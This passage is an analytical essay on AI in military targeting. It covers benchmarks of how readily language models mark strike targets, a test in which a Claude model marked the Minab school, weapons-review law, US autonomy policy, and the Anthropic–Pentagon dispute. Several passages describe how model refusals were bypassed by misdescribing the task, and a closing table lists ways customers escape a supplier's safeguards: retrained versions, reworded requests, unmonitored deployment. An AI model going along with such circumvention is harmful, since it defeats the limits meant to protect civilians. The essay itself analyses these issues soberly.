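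Engineers can also change a model's norms without meaning to. To fit a model onto a small device, they may store its internal numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. Turning on a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that had one.

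### Refusing is different from judging

Models sometimes decline military requests altogether. Li and colleagues conclude that these refusals are "completely decoupled" from compliance.

| Model | Requests refused | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% |
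| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% |

The table does not support a claim that strong. Across all nine models, refusal and compliance have a correlation of about 0.7, largely because the three smallest models score low on both. But among the three commercial models at the top, the one that refused most was not the most compliant.

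The regional pattern of refusals is better evidence. All three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, even though Li and colleagues say these involved similar violence and humanitarian dilemmas. Refusals seem to have depended on how politically sensitive a conflict was rather than on whether an attack would be lawful. The pattern is also clearer evidence of regional bias than Drinkall's, though it concerns which wars a model will discuss rather than which targets it selects.

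Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *ARMOR 2025*, where they put 519 multiple-choice questions to 21 models. The questions came from the US law of war manual, training material on rules of engagement, and ethics regulations. The models answered 81% to 95% of the questions correctly, and none refused more than 1.7%.

The high scores do not contradict WARBENCH, because the questions mostly test whether a model knows the rule. One question describes a strike expected to cause 15 civilian casualties for a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules of proportionality and precaution, so the model does not have to decide whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Johns and colleagues themselves warn that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

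They also count every refusal as a failure because it leaves an officer without help on a lawful question. Someone worried about misuse would count many of the same refusals as successes, so the people who design a test add their own norm about when a model should refuse.

### Newer models and the Minab school

In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a test of current models. It generated nearly 200 drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked the models to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of responses and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. Many refusals disappeared when the researchers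 misdescribed the task, and no automatic filter blocked a request.

These percentages measure how willing models were to mark targets, not how often they erred, since marking a tank counts the same as marking an ambulance. Among the errors, Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene, and several models marked surrendering soldiers.

Vals also used real satellite images of Minab, where the school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 82%. OpenAI's three models never marked the school, but a model that marked nothing would get the same result. It is more useful to compare how often each model marked the compound but not the school.

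This result weakens Albergotti's argument that AI would probably have avoided the Minab mistake, at least for a model given only the image. It does not show that Claude selected the school in the real attack, and the published evidence still points to the old database entry.

NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic told Bloomberg the test assessed image recognition, not Claude's competence in any real military operation. Anthropic also said that the uses in the test clearly broke its rules and that more safeguards were coming. Its point about image recognition is fair, but a system can't help an officer apply the rule of distinction if it can't tell a school from a barracks.

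How often models marked targets changed sharply between versions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link Anthropic's change to the constitution it published in January 2026, a document describing how Claude should behave, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. Anthropic also changed other things between the two models, so the timing does not prove the link. A military that upgraded from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 would still have received a very different targeting assistant without asking for it. Drinkall calls this unplanned influence "ideological drift".

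Drinkall's results for GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 are therefore weak evidence of how later models choose targets. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that newer models also differ in simulated nuclear crises, where Claude escalated more readily than GPT-5.2 in open-ended scenarios. However, it studied escalation rather than the choice of targets.

### Do militaries use models this way?

There is no public evidence that any military lets a language model choose strikes from a menu, as in Drinkall's crises. WARBENCH is closer to Thunderforge, which Drinkall describes as a Pentagon prototype for drafting operations plans and simulating their outcomes. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* mentions reports that forces have used Anthropic's models in operations, and Maven can use Claude to summarise documents. A bad summary could still mislead a planner, but none of these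 tests measures that risk.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls this a testing gap and argues for assessing systems under the conditions in which forces actually use them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one such use, a tool whose optional AI flags civilians near a target for an officer to confirm or reject. A realistic test of that tool would count the civilians it missed and how often officers rejected a correct warning.

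Officers may also defer to software less than critics fear. In an experiment described by Carnegie Endowment (2026), participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. This is evidence against automatic trust in software, although approving one strike in an experiment is different from approving dozens under pressure, as the +972 sources described doing.

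Language models are more likely to affect autonomous weapons indirectly than by guiding them. *Это доступно каждому*, from the Ukrainian news site 24tv, reports that Vals tested commercial models rather than the versions supplied to militaries. It also reports that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon does not yet use the most advanced models directly in autonomous weapons. Vals considers such models too slow, and a drone's onboard computer too limited, to guide a drone in real time. It worries more that developers will use the models to label battlefield footage in bulk as training data for targeting software. If a model labels ambulances as targets and nobody checks the labels, that mistake could end up in a weapon's target profile.

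## Legal review of weapons, and the US rules on autonomy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The review gives a state the chance to notice problems before anyone uses the weapon, such as a target profile built from mislabelled images or sensors that fail in rain.

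Few states seem to carry out these reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries had a known practice of reviewing weapons, although more than 170 have joined the treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined but review their weapons. The US does so as policy and denies that Article 36 binds countries outside the treaty. Most states keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough they are.

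### Is it a weapon?

The reviewer first has to decide whether the duty to review applies. A weapon is an instrument for attacking people or objects, and states generally include the equipment it needs to carry out the attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, want a missile's targeting sensor examined along with the missile. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, as one weapon system because detecting a rocket and intercepting it are one continuous process.

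Decision-support software does not form such a chain, because a person decides whether to attack. Buchan nevertheless argues that Article 36 covers Lavender, the Gospel and a third Israeli program, Where's Daddy?, which tracks marked people to their homes. He classes them as means of warfare, a category for equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside this category.

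This reading makes sense, since a program that proposes thousands of targets can affect civilians more than a new type of bomb. It is also very broad, because the test Buchan relies on covers any surveillance system whose information is used in targeting. That could include the database that listed the Minab school as a naval building. A reviewer would examine how such a database works but would be unlikely to check every entry.

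American policy requires legal review only for weapons and weapon systems, so Maven would probably not need one unless lawyers considered it an integral part of a weapon.

Methods of warfare, the general ways a force uses its weapons, also need a review. Buchan gives the example of attacking with a swarm of AI-enabled drones. The force's earlier approval of the individual drone would not be enough, because a swarm may behave in ways that a single drone does not.

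### What the reviewer compares with the law

The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, rather than every way someone might misuse it. For Harpy, that means searching a chosen area for air-defence radars. The reviewer then checks whether a treaty specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If none does, the general rules apply, including the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

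Buchan suggests that a reviewer could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against unoccupied buildings and vehicles but forbid its use against people.

In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon is equivalent to firing blind if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. The ICRC adds that a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changed how it worked during an attack.

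Buchan also worries about opaque software and warns that good test results without an explanation may be "more luck than judgement". But he gives the reviewer more choices. The technical experts must show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and should reject it if those limits would be impossible or inadequate.

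Buchan's approach is more practical, because a system can be predictable in a narrow setting even if nobody can explain each result. The ICRC's concern is stronger when the setting changes, because engineers who can't explain the system's results may not know whether fresh snow or a new paint scheme will matter until the weapon makes a mistake.

The review must cover all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law. Approval of a sentry gun for use against an invading army does not extend to guarding a peacetime border.

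In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain's defence ministry published its own five in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Buchan points out that Article 36 requires no ethical review, so a weapon could pass the legal test but fall short of its own ministry's principles.

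### How much testing is enough?

Article 36 sets no minimum standard and does not require reviewers to be engineers. Buchan says they must still understand how the developers trained and tested the system. He doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field could understand this for complex AI, even though Article 36 would allow them to conduct a review.

Testers would need about 3 ÷ *p* independent trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that a weapon's true error rate is below *p*.

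| Error rate that testers want to rule out | Trials needed without a single mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or higher | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 or higher | About 30,000 |

The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so three thousand perfect runs in a desert are poor evidence of how the weapon would perform in a town. Buchan adds that developers may have trained the system on incomplete, biased or artificial data, and that an enemy could alter a school bus so that software misclassifies it as a military transport. Testers therefore need people who try to fool the weapon, as well as many ordinary trials.

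### Approval with conditions

Whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is near the target at the time, which a reviewer cannot know years in advance. The reviewer can ask whether the weapon makes it harder for a commander to follow the law, and attach conditions if it does.

Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that attacks targets matching programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions for using it. Australia's official guide provides for this kind of result, in which a weapon is generally lawful but comes with "employment considerations".

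A checklist works only if the people using the weapon receive it and have time to follow it. Engineers could instead program the gun to lock above a certain speed, which would protect civilians even if the crew had never seen the review. Some conditions are harder to automate, such as a ban on using the vehicle where refugees may be on the road.

### When a change needs a new review

Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" again after a material change. Software that protects a military's own networks would need another review if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. A change in a state's legal obligations would also require another review. Buchan rejects the idea that reviewers must examine AI weapons continuously.

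Australia goes further than he thinks the treaty requires. Its 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from first design through their years in service. Britain's published policy is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability. Britain also reviews weapons it buys from countries that have already approved them, because another country's approval does not satisfy its own duty.

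The Australian approach suits learning software better. Under Buchan's test, somebody must notice a change and recognise that it is material before requesting a legal review. A model that adjusts itself in small steps may never produce one obvious change, even if it behaves very differently after a year. The ICRC wants a new review whenever machine learning alters how a weapon selects or attacks targets. A force could make that workable by stopping the software from learning in the field and releasing updates in numbered versions, but it would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

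### How targeting narrows the choice

A weapon that has passed review can still be used in an unlawful attack. Before each attack, the people who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This duty is harder to assign when a weapon chooses the target after launch.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that selecting a target is a series of steps that each rule out some candidates. He uses NATO's procedure for planned attacks to show where verification takes place, and divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one.

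| Stage | What people do | What it adds to verification |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find and locate possible targets, to standards of accuracy set beforehand | First information |
| Development | Build a file on each candidate and consult lawyers | More information and a first legal assessment |
| Quality control | Check that the intelligence is accurate and current | A judgement of reliability |
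| Validation | Decide whether the target is lawful and allowed by the rules of engagement | Legal status |
| Nomination and approval | Rank the valid targets and ask the commander to approve some of them | Confirmation that the legal status still holds |
| Positive identification | Match the person or object in view to the approved target | Confirmation of the individual target |

The earlier stages deal with a description in a file, which only the last stage connects to a real object. Sari therefore holds that verification is incomplete until that stage, and that information must stay current up to the attack. When a target appears unexpectedly, a small team may have to go through the same steps in minutes.

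If positive identification only confirms that a building is the one in the file, it cannot correct a file that wrongly describes a school as part of a naval base.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks no fixed level of certainty can suit every attack, because both the military advantage and the danger of a mistake vary.

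### Which steps the weapon takes over

With Harpy, people complete the legal part before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, load the signatures and set how close a match must be. Harpy then only has to pick out an individual radar. Sari considers this a modest transfer of the duty, because the signal Harpy detects also defines the target category.

His second example is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael with software that recognises targets. Normally the pilot assigns each bomb a target. Rafael has said that the customer decides whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else, and that the company might later add automatic selection of a second target. Sari then imagines a similar weapon searching an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery whose positions nobody knows. The weapon classifies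 what it finds, ranks the matches and tracks one until impact.

This weapon takes over much more of the verification. It recognises learned visual features that only correlate with military equipment, so its accuracy depends on how well those features distinguish a launcher from a lorry. If it also adjusted its own target profiles, it would begin to change the legal category that people had approved.

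### Where Sari and the Red Cross disagree

The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, so it wants them to judge every possible strike before an autonomous weapon is activated. Sari replies that they cannot complete that judgement at that point, because there is no individual target yet to verify. If people must make every part of the judgement themselves, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

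The ICRC reasonably answers that if a commander knows that everything in an area that could match the target profile is an enemy warship, the judgement covers whichever ship the weapon finds. But this depends on knowing what is in the area, which can change because ships and vehicles move.

Sari concludes that a machine may perform all four parts of verification if it can meet the legal standard. He argues that the treaty places the duty on people but does not prescribe the tools they use. Software that holds fire below a set level of confidence could satisfy the rule that objects whose status is in doubt be treated as civilian.

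That last step is less reliable than it looks. Suppose software recognises 99% of rocket launchers and mistakes 1% of lorries for launchers. These figures and the numbers of vehicles are invented.

| Area | Launchers | Lorries | Launchers matched | Lorries matched | Share of matches that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Main road | 10 | 200 | 9.9 | 2 | 83% |
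| Town | 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 | Just under 50% |

The software is equally good in all three places. Its matches might satisfy any of the national standards in the desert, but they would fail even Norway's in the town, where a match is slightly more likely than not to be a lorry. As with Patriot's alarms, whether a match meets the standard depends on how many harmless objects the system encounters. Somebody therefore has to know roughly what traffic to expect before launching the weapon.

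This supports the ICRC's demand for tight limits on where and how long such weapons operate, even if Sari is right that the law permits a machine to complete the verification. The ICRC and Sari would probably both accept Harpy over an empty desert. They differ most over a very accurate weapon sent to find and attack requisitioned lorries near a town. The ICRC would rule it out, because a lorry's legal status changes with its use. Sari would ask whether the weapon could establish that status reliably enough at the time.

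Sari and the ICRC are closer on keeping a person involved, since both accept that the law can require it. Sari thinks it does, other things being equal, if a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. But he allows for cases in which the delay would destroy the military advantage.

Proportionality is also a problem, because nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage until there is a target. Sari describes three ways to handle this after launch. The weapon could send information back to a person, which takes time. It could make the assessment itself, which he considers beyond current AI. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would greatly limit its usefulness. The last option is the safest for a weapon that works alone, provided it can detect the risk.

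### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". A drone that finishes its attack on a truck chosen by its pilot would normally be semi-autonomous.

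The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People may exercise that judgement when they choose where to send the weapon and what it may attack, so they need not approve every shot. The wording can cover weapons as different as Phalanx and a long-range drone, but it leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV noted that this standard falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

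The 2023 edition requires a legal review. Developers must also test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further input.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

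The directive exempts several types of weapon from senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks by objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

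The second exemption is understandable, since a ship cannot defend itself with a weapon that fires too late. But a new system like Patriot could qualify for it when guarding a crewed base, despite Patriot's record of shooting down friendly aircraft. The military must therefore rely more on testing to catch problems that senior officials would otherwise help catch.

The 2023 edition calls for new approval if a modified weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ enough to change its risks substantially. This is more specific than Buchan's test of material change, because it lists the intended targets and surroundings as well as the software. Officials still have to decide what counts as a substantial change in risk.

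### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to choose what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future describes a future move from systems in which a person starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

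The AI's classification depends on which actions it would start. Redirecting a surveillance drone is still decision support, but an AI that fires unless somebody stops it is a supervised autonomous weapon, like Patriot in automatic mode. The chapter describes a possible future and does not approve any particular weapon, so it is weaker evidence of current practice than its language might suggest.

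The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It gives more attention to reducing civilian harm than the 2024 edition. According to the doctrine, AI will compare information from several sources and improve the quality of target data. That could help with old records like the one for Minab, if the sources are independent and somebody acts on the warnings.

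A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. That can be accurate only if the official did not count the older automation in Phalanx and Patriot as AI. Reviewers would do better to ask what a weapon does than whether its software counts as AI.

In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In August, Sari still cited the 2023 edition of the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the definitions and points to the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions matter because a weapon that officials class as semi-autonomous can avoid the senior review.

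Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons set a ten-day deadline for their legal review. That may be enough for lawyers who receive complete test results for a familiar type of gun. It would be very little time if the testing had to happen in the same ten days, because ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 300 error-free trials a day. Drones are an urgent threat, so a short deadline has a purpose. Reviewers could meet it safely by first approving a narrow use, such as firing at small drones over an empty range, and widening the approval as they gather more evidence.

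### Changes after approval

Legal review works best on features that stay the same. It can catch banned ammunition, a sensor that fails in fog or a missing self-destruct mechanism. A reviewer who compared Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles with the flight paths of landing aircraft might have found the flaw that contributed to the Tornado's loss.

Many of the choices in an engagement objective can change later without new hardware. Buchan's test of material change would probably give these answers:

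| Change | Who can make it | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the recognition software | Supplier or military engineers | Yes, if it affects which objects match |
| Staff add a radar signature | Intelligence staff | Unclear, because the function stays the same but the targets change |
| Officers lower the required certainty | Commanders or operators | Yes, if the effect is large, though they may see it as an ordinary setting |
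| Operators extend the search into a town | Commanders | Yes, if the original review did not cover towns |
| Ministers change the points for each target | Government | Probably not, if pilots still choose the targets |
| A military building becomes a school | The people who own or use it | No, because the weapon has not changed |

Lowering the required certainty can matter as much as installing new software. Suppose an area contains ten launchers and 1,000 lorries. At a strict setting, a weapon correctly identifies eight launchers and misidentifies one lorry as a launcher, so 89% of its matches are correct. At a looser setting, it correctly identifies 9.5 launchers on average but also misidentifies 20 lorries, so only 32% of its matches are correct. An officer who wanted to miss fewer launchers could make that change in seconds. Officers reportedly made a similar change to Lavender when they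 ran short of targets.

Only verification before each attack can detect the last change in the table, so a state cannot use a weapon's approval in a legal review as a substitute for checking its targets.

For the other changes, a force could record the software version, signature library, certainty setting and type of area that the reviewers approved, and lock the weapon if any of them differed. The lock would be dangerous if an enemy introduced a new radar overnight and the defenders had to wait weeks for permission to add its signature. Reviewers could avoid this by approving a range of settings in advance and testing the weapon at the limits of that range, including the loosest certainty setting in the busiest area where commanders are allowed to use it.

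## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier may set limits

Legal reviewers usually work for the state that will use the weapon. In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to set its own limits on the US military by refusing to let the Pentagon use its language model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by excluding the company as a "supply chain risk". The two sides have been in court since March.

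### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military usage policy was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

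That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the weapons limit was meant to prevent Claude from being used in an autonomous weapon system, where it would identify an object as a military target, decide that the criteria for attack are met, and launch the strike. The limit would not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also allowed the military to use Claude to develop weapons.

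### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the California court later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

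Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received formal notices under two different laws on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

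The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the announcement. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support its operations there, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The phase-out period allowed this, and removing a working tool during the war would also have been risky. Still, the continued use is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was an urgent danger. It is not evidence that Claude chose targets, in Minab or elsewhere.

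### Two laws, two rulings

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in a California court and in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It filed two suits because Congress requires companies to bring challenges under one of the laws directly to the D.C. Circuit. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
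|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it stated its limits openly and nothing suggested sabotage | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | Serious errors | Harmless errors |
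| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, the Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The D.C. Circuit case depended on how the court read the word "manipulate". The Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that somebody may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse tasks is manipulation in this sense. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

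Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", limit the law to hostile or deceptive manipulation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows that the majority's reading could let the government exclude a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Henderson's reading fits a law about sabotage better, though the majority can fairly answer that Congress wrote "any person" here and "adversary" in the other law.

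The appeals court held that the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It did not declare Anthropic's limits unlawful or order the company to drop them. Other federal agencies may still buy Claude under this ruling, and the California court's permanent injunction against the wider measures remains in force, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

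The courts disagreed most directly about motive. Katsas, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on the subject in January, and acted only when he rejected the clause. Lin relied on Michael's memo justifying the designation, in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

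Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon ended the relationship, but not why Hegseth also told contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for that order. Lin had to rule on the order, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

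### The Pentagon's case: who decides on force

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Even someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits might not want a private company to set them, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and the next supplier could set worse limits.

The Pentagon also worried that it could not get exceptions to the limits quickly enough. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get one. A Patriot crew facing a missile would have no time for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military operations.

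Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The majority nevertheless thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

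Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case, makes the argument without Hegseth's rhetoric. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once the military depends on its product. His objection is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company's product.

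Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limit would have restricted the military little at the time. But according to the new targeting doctrine two months later, war might require "completely autonomous systems". This gives the Pentagon a reason to keep the option of using them, and Anthropic a reason to want more than a spokesman's assurance.

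"Any lawful use" also restrains the military less than it may seem to. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, and the June memorandum requires the department to update it. Because the Pentagon can rewrite rules it promises to follow, it keeps most of the decision about which uses are allowed.

### Anthropic's case: what the model can do

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei told Michael in January that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. A developer knows things about its model that a buyer may not, such as the unusual inputs that make it fail.

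Later evidence supports Anthropic on this point, since a newer Claude model usually marked the Minab school as a military target in the Vals tests. A military version with better information might do better, but nobody has published a test showing that a language model can safely select and attack targets on its own.

Concerns about reliability are a better argument for testing a model than for a standing ban on some of its uses. The Pentagon evaluates each model before approving it, and a limit based on poor performance should end once the model performs well enough. Anthropic also had a moral objection that no test result would resolve. It told the court that removing its limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

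Anthropic's limits were also narrow. They would not have stopped the military from using Claude in a program like Lavender, provided an officer approved each strike, even after only a brief review. The surveillance limit protected Americans but not foreigners. Someone whose main concern is civilian deaths in other countries could reasonably think Anthropic chose the wrong limits.

Others object mainly to the Pentagon's methods. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired senior officers. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). Henderson warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security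 threat".

### How a supplier's limit works

A supplier can set limits through the contract, the product or its choice of customers, but a customer can get around each of these.

| Mechanism | How it limits the customer | How the customer can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | Negotiate the terms away, or break them where the supplier cannot see |
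| Usage policy | The supplier lists prohibited uses, which customers accept as a condition of access | Obtain an exemption or a separate policy |
| Model training | The model declines certain requests | Ask for a version with different training, describe the task differently, or use another model |
| Monitoring | Software flags or blocks prohibited requests | Run the model where the supplier's software cannot block anything |
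| Refusal to sell | The customer gets no access | Buy from a competitor, use a freely downloadable model, or compel the supplier by law |

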